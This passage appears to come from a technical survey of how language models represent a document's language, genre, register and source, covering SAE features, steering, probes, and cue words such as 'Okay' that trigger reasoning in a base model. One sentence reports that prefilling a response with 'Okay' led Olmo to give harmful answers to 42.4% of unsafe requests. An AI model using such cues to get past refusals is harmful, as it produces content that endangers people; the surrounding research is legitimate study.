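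On Llama, LangFIR succeeded about 95% of the time for Spanish, French and German, but only 13% for Vietnamese and 8% for Dutch. Steering with the difference of means succeeded 74% of the time for Vietnamese and 81% for Dutch, so the model could write both languages. For Portuguese, LangFIR's success rate was 97% on one dataset, 95% on another and 1% on a third. The test on the third dataset used an earlier layer and a stricter threshold for selecting features, so the failure may be due to those settings rather than to Portuguese itself.

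Naming the language worked less well when the prompt included a long English passage and a question about it, and the models usually answered in English anyway. Across three models and five languages, the average score for answers was 10.8 with the instruction and 19.4 with LangFIR. Wong and colleagues suspect that the long passage makes the models more likely to continue in English. If so, the text a model reads influences its output language even when the prompt specifies another one.

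Successful steering doesn't show that the models use one variable for both reading and writing. Wong and colleagues selected their features while the models read the target language, but the models were also predicting the next word in that language, so the features could have represented the output language.

When Andrylie and colleagues generated 100 texts per language without a prompt, stronger steering produced more text in the target language but also more incoherent text. They counted even one meaningful piece of a foreign word as a change of language, so their results don't show that the model switched languages for the whole passage.

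### Mixed languages and foreign names

Text that combines languages is a better test of what the features represent. Andrylie and colleagues built a classifier that counts how often each language's features are active across all tokens and layers, then picks the language with the highest count. In Llama 3.2 1B, it did almost as well as fastText at identifying 15 languages, but it classified a German sentence about the chess player Olga Girya as Russian.

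The sentence gives her name in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Features for German remained active, while features for Russian responded to the current words, firing on the Cyrillic text. One Russian feature in layer 10 also fired on the name in Latin letters, much as the French neuron in Pythia fires on French names.

As with the French names, this activity makes more sense if the features predict the language of the next few tokens than if they estimate the language of the whole sentence. The classifier's mistake may also be partly due to its method, because Russian had twice as many features as German and the counts don't correct for this.

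A count can't show whether the German features weakened as the Russian ones strengthened, which should happen if the features estimate the document's language. Researchers could test for this with words that Spanish and Portuguese share but use at different rates.

The choice of SAE could make this test's result misleading. The SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B allow only 32 active features per token, so a strong Portuguese feature could displace a weak Spanish one even if the model treated the two independently. The Gemma 2 SAEs that Andrylie and colleagues used have no such limit, so competition between their features would be easier to attribute to the model.

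Some features also respond to words outside their assigned language. A Turkish feature in layer 10 fires strongly on verb endings in Romance languages, and a Japanese feature in layer 8 fires on pieces of Bulgarian words. Their strongest activations therefore do not reliably indicate Turkish or Japanese. These features still fire much more often in their assigned language, so averages over single-language texts can make them look specific to that language.

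### Natural language inside code

A Python file can contain German comments, so its programming language and natural language are separate variables. A higher estimate that a line of code is Python should lower the estimate that it is Java, but shouldn't by itself lower the estimate that the file contains German.

Andrylie and colleagues saw signs of this separation in code generated during steering. When they raised the German features, Llama 3.2 1B wrote a Python condition and a print command in the usual syntax, but the sentence to be printed was in German. More generally, the model wrote comments and quoted text in the target language and kept keywords in English. The researchers applied the same steering at every token, so the model must have combined it with information about whether the next token was code or prose.

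This could be the counterpart of the Go neuron in Pythia, which stops firing in comments. But Python's grammar often leaves few choices for the next token, so a moderate push towards German may be too weak to replace "if" or "print" even without a dedicated signal for code. Comparing the push's effect on equally predictable tokens in code and in English prose would help tell these explanations apart.

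The methods for selecting natural-language features would also need care when applied to programming languages. Java and C# share many keywords, so a feature might be active on 40% of Java tokens and 25% of C# tokens. SAE-LAPE would reject that feature, even if the model could distinguish the two languages by combining it with others. LangFIR removes features for punctuation and spacing if random tokens also activate them, but in code, braces and indentation can be among the best evidence of a file's language.

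## Genre and register

Genre is the kind of text, such as a recipe, a review or a news report. A news report and an opinion column about the same election differ in genre but may share most of their vocabulary, whereas texts in different languages differ in almost every word. Register is a variety of language tied to a situation of use, such as informal chat or legal prose. A recipe can be chatty or formal, and a contract and a lawyer's letter are different genres in much the same register.

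Researchers don't agree on how to use the terms "genre" and "register". Laippala, Rönnqvist and colleagues (2022), in *Register identification from the unrestricted open Web*, call news reports and recipes registers, as corpus linguists usually do. They also describe a distinction between register markers, which occur throughout a text, and genre markers, such as the date and the recipient's name in a business letter. Because register markers recur, a feature for legal prose could stay active through a contract even if the model retained little from earlier in the text. If only the opening of a letter marks its genre, the model has to retain that information.

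### Disputed labels and mixed texts

People often disagree about a text's genre, though rarely about its language. The Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE) contains nearly 50,000 web pages, each labelled by four people. Their votes often split between narrative and opinion, and Laippala and colleagues attribute the most frequent splits to pages that combine two kinds of text. In *Beyond the English Web* (2021), annotators' agreement before discussion, measured as an F1 score, was 78% for French pages and 84% for Swedish ones.

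Calibration is hard to test because, if a feature's value corresponds to 50% news and 50% opinion, the model might be unsure which of the two it is reading, or it might represent the text as a mixture of both. Uncertainty should shrink as the model reads more of the text, whereas the value for a true mixture should stay near 50%.

### How topic gives genre away

Genre also correlates with topic. Roussinov and Sharoff (2023), in *BERT Goes Off-Topic*, give the example of a classifier that identifies lists of frequently asked questions by words like "hurricane", because hurricanes were a common subject of such lists in its training data.

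One experiment tested how well genre classifiers handle topics that their training documents avoid, using six genres and 25 topics. For each topic, one classifier was trained on the documents most related to it and another on the documents least related to it, and both were tested on new documents about the topic. With 1,000 training documents per genre, the F1 score of RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, was 94.9% when the training documents covered the topic and 78.8% when they avoided it. With 30 per genre, the scores were 77.0% and 52.1%.

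A posterior estimate of genre should respond to topic, by an amount that depends on how closely topic and genre go together in the training data. Suppose a text's style is 20 times as probable in a news report as in a review, while its subject, music, is 8 times as probable in a review (invented figures). If the genres are equally common, and style and subject are independent within each genre, the odds are 20 to 8 in favour of news, a probability of 0.71. A model that ignored the subject would give 0.95, which is too confident. A feature that rises for music but hardly responds to style would be detecting topic rather than genre.

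### Probing Mistral-7B for genre

In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict a text's genre from the activations of the open model Mistral-7B. At each layer, they averaged the activations over the text and trained a range of standard classifiers on the averages.

They used two datasets. To make the first, they had a version of Mistral tuned to follow instructions write texts in response to 669 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo then split these texts into 3,914 chunks, mostly paragraphs, and labelled them, and people removed the mislabelled ones. The second was CORE, with its detailed categories merged into eight.

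| Dataset | Labels | Best macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated chunks | Instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative, code | 0.98 |
| CORE | News report, informational, opinion, sports report, personal blog, persuasion, discussion, instructional | 0.71 |

Macro F1 weights every category equally, so the smallest CORE category determines an eighth of the score even though it has only 214 texts, about 43 of them in the test set. On both datasets, scores rose with depth in the network.

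The 0.98 score is less impressive than it looks. The probe could have recognised code and speech by their distinctive punctuation. Each prompt produced about six chunks, so if chunks from the same text were in both the training and test sets, the probe could also have used their shared subject. The paper reports the best result from many classifiers and layers, which favours results that are high by chance.

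As a control, Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues trained the same probes on a copy of Mistral with random weights. These probes did worse, which the researchers took as evidence that the original probes rely on true representations and not on spurious correlations. But probes on the trained model could do better even if the model represented topic and not genre. Training gives related words such as "striker" and "goalkeeper" similar vectors, which makes topic easier to read, whereas in a random network their vectors have nothing in common.

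### What counting words would achieve

A classifier that uses only word frequencies would be a harder baseline to beat. In *Exploring the role of lexis and grammar for the stable identification*, Laippala, Egbert and colleagues (2021) trained linear classifiers on 26 detailed CORE categories. Word frequencies alone gave an F1 score of 70.8%, grammatical tags alone 59.9%, and the two together 74.5%.

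The 70.8% is almost the same as the probes' 0.71, but the scores aren't directly comparable. The word-count study kept only pages on which at least three of the four annotators agreed, about half the corpus. It also weighted categories by size, so news articles made up nearly a third of the score. Both choices probably made the task easier, while having 26 categories instead of eight made it harder. BERT, a neural network that the 2022 study trained to classify CORE pages, reached only 68% on the full corpus, so the choice of pages and labels evidently matters at least as much as the method.

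A classifier that uses only word counts would probably score close to 0.71 on the eight merged labels. Until someone tests this, the CORE result doesn't show that Mistral's activations contain any information about genre beyond vocabulary.

Some of that vocabulary is about genre and some is about topic. When Laippala and colleagues retrained their best classifier on 100 different samples of CORE, past-tense verbs were among the 50 strongest cues for news every time. The word "uk" was in the top 50 84 times, and "argentina" was there 78 times.

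BERT was most accurate when given the beginning of a page. The Mistral probes were given an average over the whole text, so they can't show whether Mistral also identifies genre early.

### Slang words in Gemma

In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) controlled for vocabulary more directly by using English, Hebrew and Russian sentences containing words with both a literal and a slang meaning. For example, "fire" appears in a sentence about London burning and in "That movie was straight fire." They looked for features of informal register in dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model tuned to follow instructions.

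They recorded the features only at the ambiguous word. If they had averaged over the sentence, a feature for "movie" or "straight" might have looked like a feature for slang. At "fire" itself, the current word is the same in both sentences, so any difference in activation must come from the words before it. They gave each feature a score:

score = share of slang uses where it is active − share of literal uses where it is active

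The control is imperfect because the score pools all the ambiguous words, so a feature for a single word that is mostly slang in the dataset would also score well. This is a particular risk in Hebrew, where five words account for 78.5% of the slang uses.

Kialy and colleagues then took the 100 highest-scoring features in each language. Nine features were on all three lists at layer 9, and ten at layer 20. When the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the average overlap was 0.74 features and the largest was 7. Most features on the lists were still specific to one language. The table shows how often the two strongest shared features at layer 20 were active.

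| Feature | English: slang / literal | Hebrew: slang / literal | Russian: slang / literal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35440 | 59.9% / 7.8% | 24.0% / 2.8% | 28.8% / 1.3% |
| 93521 | 40.7% / 1.0% | 13.4% / 0.3% | 43.0% / 1.0% |

The directions of these features promote words such as "dudes", "vibes" and "swag". But the overlap across languages might partly reflect shared meanings. All three word lists include a word for "fire" that means "great" as slang, so a feature for enthusiastic praise could also recur across languages. Praise can't explain all of the overlap, since the slang terms also include words like "off" and "man".

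To steer the model, Kialy and colleagues averaged the directions of the ten shared features and added the result at every generated token. GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of the output from 0 to 1. Across six languages not used to find the features, including Japanese and Amharic, formality averaged 0.55 with the strongest formal steering and 0.25 with the strongest informal steering. Directions built from random features had almost no effect in English and German, the only languages in which they were tested.

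The ratings are noisy, correlating with human ratings at 0.77 in English but only 0.37 in Russian. Most of the prompts are also the start of an opinion, such as "In my opinion, the movie was", so a push towards enthusiasm could look like a push towards informality. The researchers acknowledge that they did not control for differences in meaning, topic and emotion between slang and literal uses.

### The word or the document

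A feature that is active at a slang word could represent the register of the document or just the meaning of that word. Literal uses of the same words are the best evidence for which it is. Most came from the same sources as the slang uses, such as film subtitles and social media, so many of them are probably in informal text as well. A feature for the document's register should therefore also be active at "sick" in a sentence like "I think I better go home before I'm sick." Feature 93521 was active on 1% or less of literal uses in every language, so it seems to represent the meaning of the word.

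Feature 93521 was also inactive on about 59% of English slang uses. Seeing it active raises the log-odds of slang by 3.7, while seeing it inactive lowers them by only 0.5. A feature that estimated the probability of slang would be active on most clear cases, although the dictionary may have split that estimate among several features.

Steering changed the tone of whole sentences, but this does not establish the document-level interpretation. The researchers applied the steering at every token, so the effect could last even if the feature normally turns off after one word. Kialy and colleagues distinguish slang from informal register, which often shows in looser syntax across a whole sequence. Measuring the features' activations on ordinary words such as "the" and "was", in both casual and formal text, would show whether they track more than slang.

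### Features for legal prose and fiction

Gibson's neuron for legal language in GPT-2 Small, like the one for British English, combines cues from roughly the last 50 tokens. A steady supply of legal terms should therefore keep the legal neuron's input high, but this is a prediction from the calculation, not a recording of the neuron throughout a contract.

In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary of 82,944 entries on a model that writes novels. They kept six features or groups of features and measured how much ablating each one lowered the log-odds of a fitting word against a contrasting one, such as "conflict" against "peace". A test counts as supporting if ablation had the expected effect.

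| Feature or group | Average fall in log-odds | Supporting tests |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conflict | 0.847 | 79% |
| Immediate threat | 0.527 | 83% |
| Investigation of hidden truth | 0.142 | 62% |
| Survival at a cost | 0.138 | 61% |
| Secret or uncanny discovery | 0.018 | 44% |
| Explanatory paragraphs about the story | 0.016 | 53% |

A fall of 0.847 means the odds of the fitting word were 2.3 times as high with the feature as without it. Most of these features track what is happening in a story, so they don't separate fiction from other writing. The group for explanatory paragraphs comes closest to tracking a genre, but it had almost no effect on the tested words.

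Zierstek and colleagues observe that some features fire mainly on single words while others stay active across extended passages, but they don't report how long each of the six stays active. The passages they examined averaged about 120 tokens, which is too short to show whether a feature stays active through a chapter. None of the six has been shown to stay active throughout a document, and neither have the legal neuron or the slang features in Gemma.

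### Separating genre from topic

The simplest control, used by Roussinov and Sharoff, is to train a probe on documents that avoid a topic and test it on documents about that topic. This control works less well when a topic occurs almost entirely in one genre. In their collection, for example, most texts about law were news reports.

Writing the same content in several genres prevents a probe from using topic to identify genre. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses a related design to study medical answers. It trains probes to distinguish correct from incorrect answers in textbook prose, then tests them on new facts in four registers, so a drop in accuracy shows how much a probe depends on register. To study genre, researchers could write every set of facts as a news report, a story and a forum post, then train the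 probe on some sets and test it on others.

The fiction model's training data pairs each chapter with a plan that lists its events as bullet points. The plan and the chapter share characters and plot but differ in genre, so a feature for narrative prose should activate weakly on the plan and strongly on the chapter, while a feature for conflict should activate strongly on both.

Rewriting can't remove differences in vocabulary, because genres are partly defined by their typical words. To control for these as well, researchers could place the same neutral sentence after a news report, a story and a contract about the same events, and compare the feature's activation on that sentence. Any difference would come from the earlier text. Repeating the test with 50 and 500 tokens of earlier text would show whether the difference grows with more context, and adding more neutral sentences would show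 how long it lasts.

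## The source a training document came from

A document's source is the site or collection it comes from, such as Wikipedia, a patent office or a discussion forum. Two sources can publish the same genre but differ in vocabulary, layout and accuracy. The patent neuron in Pythia responded to patent-office documents, or at least to their usual subjects and wording.

The source also affects which claims appear in a document. A language model learns to predict the next words of a text, whether or not they are true, so the best prediction after "The moon landing was" is different for an encyclopedia and a conspiracy forum. A model that can infer how reliable a source is should therefore be better at predicting the claims that source makes.

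A source's share of the training data sets its prior probability, and web data are spread very unevenly across sources. In the collection used in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, the most frequent 0.2% of web domains supplied 41.6% of the data. Identifying one of these domains from a posterior estimate should take much less evidence than identifying a small blog.

### A cue that makes a base model reason

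A base model has been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. Wang, Dravid and colleagues found in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) that a base model can start to reason carefully if its response begins with the right two tokens. Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, solved 42% of the problems in the MATH-500 mathematics test on a single attempt. It solved 78% when the researchers started its response with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". A version trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, solved 75%.

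Olmo's mid-training data, the text used in a later stage of its training, seem to explain this. They include 148,607 synthetic reasoning traces, in which another model writes out its reasoning about a problem, and 82.5% of them open with "Okay". "Okay" at the start of a paragraph is therefore evidence that the document is a reasoning trace, and the best continuation of a trace is more written-out reasoning. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 97% of the responses that began with "Okay", but only 5% of those that began with "To".

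"Hmm" opened only 13 of the traces, yet it worked almost as well as "Okay" in a model retrained on a smaller sample of these data. The model could still be inferring the source. Under Bayes' rule, a word's strength as evidence depends on how much more common it is in traces than elsewhere, and "Hmm" may also be common later in the traces.

### Comparing hidden states with training documents

Wang and colleagues also looked for signs of the source in Olmo's hidden states, the vectors in its residual stream. They collected 48,496 states from 12,738 training documents, roughly 1,600 from each of eight groups. Seven groups came from mid-training: reasoning traces, expository mathematics, "meta-reasoning" about mathematics and code, code, short questions and answers, scientific PDFs, and web pages. The eighth was a sample of earlier pretraining text. They recorded the layer 24 states at the first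 word after each document's first blank line and at up to three random positions in its first 512 tokens.

They then recorded the states while Olmo wrote its responses, at the last token of the cue and at every eighth token after it. For each recorded state, they found the ten most similar training states using cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. If seven of the ten came from reasoning traces, the share for reasoning traces was 70%.

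As a check, the most common group among each training state's neighbours was used to predict that state's group. This was right 67% of the time, against about 12.5% for guessing. The states clearly contain information about the groups, but a third of the predictions were wrong even for real training documents.

Different openings shifted the responses towards different groups. The accuracies below differ slightly from those above because they come from a run with four attempts per problem.

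| Opening word | Similarity shifts towards | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None supplied | | 41.5% |
| "Okay" | Reasoning traces | 76.9% |
| "To" | Expository mathematics | 56.7% |
| "Answer" | Short questions and answers | 17.2% |
| "Problem" | Meta-reasoning | 6.3% |

With "Problem", Olmo could restate the task and list the steps of a solution without calculating the answer. Wang and colleagues take this as a warning that similarity to reasoning text doesn't imply successful reasoning. The behavior is still compatible with correct source inference, because a model can continue the kind of document it seems to be reading without solving the problem.

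At the "Okay" cue, 92% of the neighbours came from reasoning traces, compared with 59% without a cue. About 1,000 tokens later, the shares were 71% and 64%. Most of the difference had disappeared, partly because responses without a cue also resembled reasoning traces much of the time.

### What similarity leaves open

A share of 92% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 92% probability to the text being a reasoning trace. The collection has about the same number of documents from every group, so the shares don't reflect how common each group is in the training data. They also depend on which groups the researchers chose. All the responses and some of the groups were about mathematics, so similarity of subject could account for part of the result.

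Another problem is that the current word can strongly affect the result. In ordinary web text, the share for reasoning traces was 79% at an "Okay" that began a paragraph but fell to 5% within eight tokens. A detector behaves this way, rising at a cue and then falling back. The states at "Okay" probably resemble those in reasoning traces largely because the word is the same.

The similarity lasted much longer in responses to mathematics problems. The share was still 77% at 255 tokens after an "Okay" that Olmo had written unprompted, compared with about 60% after other paragraph openings. But by then Olmo had written many more words in the style of a trace, and those words alone could have kept the similarity high. The neutral-sentence test described for genre would distinguish this explanation from the possibility that Olmo retained something from the cue.

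Wang and colleagues also inserted "Okay" later in a response. Accuracy was 69% to 71% when the word began the first or second paragraph, but 23% to 30% when it began any of the next four, which was worse than the 38% without it. The effect would also weaken if the model were computing a posterior estimate, because a longer response contains more evidence against a reasoning trace. But at the fourth paragraph, the share for reasoning traces still rose by 44 percentage points on the word itself, then by only 4 points 16 tokens later. If the earlier paragraphs were strong evidence for another source, one word shouldn't have caused such a large rise.

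The similarity measure can also miss important differences. When the researchers gave Olmo 200 unsafe requests, 42.4% of its responses were harmful if they began with "Okay" after a space, compared with 0.2% if they began with "Okay" after a full stop and a blank line. Yet both openings shifted the hidden states towards reasoning traces.

### Changing what the cue is evidence for

To test whether training data give the cue its effect, Wang and colleagues repeated 10 billion tokens of Olmo's mid-training with edited text. In one version, they replaced "Okay" with "Chicken" everywhere. In another, they also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a set of short questions and answers. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 after training on each version.

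| Training text | No cue | "Okay" | "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.8% | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| "Okay" replaced with "Chicken" | 23.3% | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| "Okay" also moved to question labels | 26.7% | 0.2% | 40.1% |

Renaming made "Chicken" work as a cue. The average share of its neighbours that came from reasoning traces also rose from 36% to 79%. In sentences about food or birds, the model still used the word in its ordinary sense.

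"Okay" kept its effect after the renaming, probably because earlier pretraining had already made it a useful cue. But the probability that the model would start a paragraph with it fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. The cue stopped working only when "Okay" became a label for short questions. The model then tended to write an unrelated question and answer, as if the word were now evidence for a different source.

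The text before the cue also matters. After similar edits for SmolLM3-3B, another open model, moved "Okay" to question labels, accuracy was 2.4% when the word followed a blank line but 25.0% when it followed the marker that normally opens a reasoning trace. This fits a model that combines evidence from both tokens, because the marker is strong evidence for a trace whatever comes next.

The SmolLM3 results are also close to a test of the prior. Increasing reasoning traces from 0.55% to 10% of the training tokens raises their prior log-odds by about 3.0. Accuracy rose from 5.4% to 9.5% without a cue, and from 19.3% to 25.1% with "Okay". But a model with 18 times as many traces to learn from may simply be better at solving problems. A better test would compare the probability of trace-like continuations after the same ambiguous opening.

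The edits show that the training data determine what a cue does, but they don't show that the model estimates the source as an intermediate step. After the renaming, the typical continuation of "Chicken" was ", let's see", and a network could store that as a direct association between words. To show an intermediate estimate, one would have to change the hidden states, for example by ablating a feature that tracks reasoning traces and checking whether several cues stop working.

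### Training with the source stated

Some researchers have given models the source directly, which lets them measure how much that information helps. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and measured how many bits of fact they stored per parameter. One eighth of the training tokens came from useful biographies, whose facts each appeared 100 times. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, a pool so large that most facts about them appeared rarely if at all.

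The rare biographies reduced the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of about 20. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful biography, capacity fell by only a factor of two. When each useful fact appeared 300 times, the model without the token stored about a third as much as a model trained on each fact 100 times with no rare biographies. The model with the token stored as much as that comparison model.

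Both sets of biographies used the same kinds of sentence, so without the token, little except the names distinguished them. The token identified the source from the start. Nothing in training stated that the token meant "useful", so the model must have learned this from the facts that followed it. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that web addresses would similarly let a model identify the sources richest in knowledge and prioritize them.

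This evidence concerns how models use their capacity during training, not whether they infer the source of unlabelled text. The useful facts also stood out because they were repeated, not because they were true, so a site that repeated the same false claims would presumably get the same priority. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) addresses reliability more directly. According to Higuchi and colleagues, it showed that tags for a source's reliability help a model prioritise better information during later training.

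*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* tested the idea on real web pages. The model described earlier saw domain names for the first 90% of training and pages without them for the last 10%. Its average score on ten tasks was 56.7%, compared with 55.7% for standard training. A model that saw domain names throughout training scored only 50.3% when tested without them, so a model that always gets the source in training can do badly when it is missing. Each figure comes from a single training run.

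Replacing every domain name with a random string gave the same 56.7%, so the benefit came from learning which documents belong together and didn't require meaningful names. But the model did use the names' meaning when it was available. On a common-sense test without worked examples, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with a trivia site's address, 53.6% with the address of a forum known for offensive content, and 54.7% with no address.

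An invented address, factquizmaster.com, also improved performance on general-knowledge questions. No training document came from that site, so the model must have relied on the words in its name. A quiz site's address may also help because it suggests that a quiz will follow, whether or not the site is reliable. These improvements therefore don't establish that the model had learned which sites to trust.

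*URLs Help, Topics Guide* could not reproduce the benefit of this training schedule, possibly because its data, models and tests were different. It did find a benefit from including web addresses with 90% of the text throughout training. With five worked examples before each question, the average score rose from 46.7% to 47.8%. Without examples, it rose only to 46.9%. Stating the source thus seemed to help mainly when the test prompts were long.

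### When stated sources weaken inference

The artificial grammars of Higuchi and colleagues show this dependence on length more clearly. Each sequence starts as a single symbol, and five rounds of rules replace every symbol with two or three others. Each round has two possible sets of rules, and the one chosen applies to the whole sequence, as a source applies to a whole document.

The table extends the earlier completion scores for five-token prompts to other prompt lengths. Each figure is the share of completions that were grammatical when the prompt had no labels.

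| Choices labelled in training | 1-token prompt | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 20% | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 0% | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

The model trained with three labels had caught up by 10 tokens. With 25 tokens, the models trained with one or three labels beat the model without labels by about six percentage points, roughly twice the reported spread. Labelling all five choices never gave a clear advantage.

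Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the inference of the grammar into two parts:

p(grammar | text) = sum over labels of p(grammar | text, label) × p(label | text)

Labels make the first factor easier to learn. But when the label is already there, the model doesn't have to infer it, so it learns to estimate the second factor less well. This matters most with short prompts, which give only weak evidence of the label, because the text of a long prompt nearly determines the label and even a poor estimator is good enough. The probes mentioned earlier support this account, since they also did badly on short prompts and caught up on longer ones.

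The completion scores are weaker evidence than they appear. A sequence counted as grammatical if any mixture of the available rules could have produced it, so a model could score 100% without identifying the right rules. The 20% score for one-token prompts has a reported spread of 40 points, which is what five runs would give if one scored 100% and four scored zero. This suggests that each model always output its most probable token. If so, a tiny difference in probability between two tokens could determine whether a whole sequence was valid, which would help explain how models with almost identical losses got such different scores.

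*Beyond URLs* trained probes to recognise 20 topics in natural text from the hidden states of models with 1.5 billion parameters. The probes did better on models trained with quality or domain labels than on the standard model, even though the test documents had no labels. They read the state at the 100th token, or at the last token of shorter documents. In the grammar experiments, the disadvantage of training with labels had largely disappeared by 100 tokens, so the two results are compatible. Probing the same models after five or ten tokens would show whether labels weaken early inference in natural text too.

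*Beyond URLs* also trained the model to predict labels placed after the document. Detailed topic and format labels raised the average task score from 46.7% to 47.3%, the same as when they came first, while URLs raised it only to 46.8%. Because the label comes last, the model must infer it from the text. The model also assigns a probability to each possible label, so researchers could cut documents off at different lengths and check directly whether those probabilities are calibrated.

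## Dictionary features that stay active over long spans

In most of the studies so far, researchers chose a property, such as French or slang, and looked for features that matched it. Another approach is to look for features that change slowly from token to token, then ask what they represent. This needs no labels, so it could reveal document-level variables that nobody thought to look for. Ordinary sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to this approach, though, because many of their features respond to single words and short phrases.

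### Why ordinary dictionaries favour single tokens

An ordinary SAE encodes each position separately. Its training loss is a sum over tokens, so a feature that stays on throughout a 500-token contract incurs the sparsity penalty 500 times, even though "this is a contract" is a single fact. If the SAE allows only about 20 active features per token, the contract feature also competes with features for the current word at every position. The contract feature may turn on and off while the model's own signal stays constant.

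Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, make the underlying assumption explicit. They show that training an SAE amounts to finding the most probable activations under a particular prior. Because the penalty adds up over tokens, this prior is a product of separate terms:

p(activations at all tokens) ∝ product over tokens of exp(−penalty at that token)

Under this prior, whether a feature is active does not depend on whether it was active at the previous token, and the expected number of active features is the same throughout a text. Neither assumption fits the two language models that Lubana and colleagues measured. The models' activations varied in more dimensions at later positions, and up to 80% of the variance at a token lay in the space spanned by the activation vectors of the preceding 500 tokens.

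The proof concerns the prior built into SAEs, which can still learn features that don't fit it. If a French direction is present at every token of a French text, an SAE can lower its error by activating a French feature at every token, although the prior penalizes such features more.

The training data add a second bias. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, note that a hidden state depends mostly on the last few tokens, and that some short phrases are over a million times as common as others. An SAE can therefore lower its average error most by learning the common phrases. In a public dictionary for GPT-2 Small, they estimated that 35% to 45% of features reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common two-token phrases. A minority of the features in layer 8 responded to none of the 212,000 most common phrases of up to six tokens. These features seemed to have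 more interesting meanings and would be a sensible place to look for document-level variables.

Lubana and colleagues propose a different design, which splits each hidden state into a part that an attention mechanism predicts from earlier tokens and a sparse remainder. They compared both parts with the slowly and quickly changing halves of Gemma-2-2B's activations, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow half and 0.54 with the fast half, while the predicted part scored 0.75 with the slow half. But the predicted part made up 74% to 81% of the reconstruction's size and explained only 11% to 17% of the variance. Much of it may therefore be common to all text. The predicted part also combines many features, so it doesn't isolate one for legal prose or French.

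### How long a signal lasts after a feature fires

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured persistence one feature at a time. They projected the hidden state at each token onto the feature's direction, which gives a number p, and calculated how much of the rise in p remained τ tokens after the feature fired:

R(τ) = (average p, τ tokens after firing − overall average p) ÷ (average p at firing − overall average p)

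If p averages 1 overall, 5 when the feature activates and 2 a hundred tokens later, then R(100) is 0.25. Because p comes directly from the language model's hidden state, R can reflect a signal too weak to activate the feature again.

Luo and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. As a control, they joined sentences from different Pile documents, with no two consecutive sentences from the same document. This keeps each sentence intact but breaks the continuity of the document.

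In both models, persistence fell much more slowly in real documents than in the control. It was still clearly above zero after 512 tokens in real documents, but reached roughly zero well before then in the control. The decline approximately followed a power law, τ^−β, with β about 0.32 for real documents and 0.87 to 0.92 for the control. At those rates, 26% of the persistence at one token would remain after 64 tokens in a real document, compared with 2% to 3% in the control.

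The control shows that persistence depends on the document and not only on the sentence. It doesn't show that the model retains the original signal, because an article about baseball contains baseball words throughout, and each one can raise the signal again. Joining unrelated sentences removes the later baseball words too.

Luo and colleagues also added a weighted copy of earlier activations to the SAE's reconstruction. Activations from the previous token removed 0.6% to 0.9% of the remaining error in Pythia and about 0.4% in Gemma. In Gemma, activations from 16 tokens earlier removed only about 0.02%. Activations from the control text gave no improvement, so the effect is real but very small. It may be small because the current hidden state already contains most of the retained information, and the SAE encodes it afresh at each token.

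### A dictionary with its own memory

A Persistent SAE gives each feature a running state. At each token, the SAE computes a new activation a(t), as usual, and uses it to update the state h(t):

h(t) = λh(t−1) + (1−λ)a(t)

It then rebuilds the model's activations from h instead of a. Each feature has its own persistence coefficient λ, between 0 and 0.999, which training adjusts along with the rest of the dictionary. (This λ is unrelated to the penalty λ used earlier.) Training gives a feature a high λ when carrying it forward helps reconstruct later hidden states.

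The table compares a fast feature (λ = 0.1) with a slow one (λ = 0.9). In one case the feature has an activation of 10 at the first token only, and in the other it has that activation at every token. Both states start at zero.

| Token | Fast, first token only | Slow, first token only | Fast, every token | Slow, every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 1.9 |
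| 5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 10.0 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 10.0 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Most features were fast. The median λ in Pythia-160M was about 0.13, and only 5% of features had a λ above roughly 0.45. These figures changed little when Luo and colleagues varied the starting values or trained on sequences of 32 to 512 tokens. Larger models tended to have slower features, and the median λ in Pythia-12B was 0.34. Features with a higher λ also had a higher R, so the coefficients reflect something about the language model. The Persistent SAEs explained 93% of the variance in Pythia-160M and 73% in Gemma, about the same as ordinary SAEs.

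### Why a decaying average is not a Bayesian update

The slow state levels off under steady evidence, as the attention average in GPT-2 Small does, whereas log-odds would keep rising. Dividing h by 1−λ would turn the state into a fading sum. But by the approximation used for British and American English, a λ of 0.9 would suit a text that switches between two equally common topics about every 20 tokens, and few documents switch that often.

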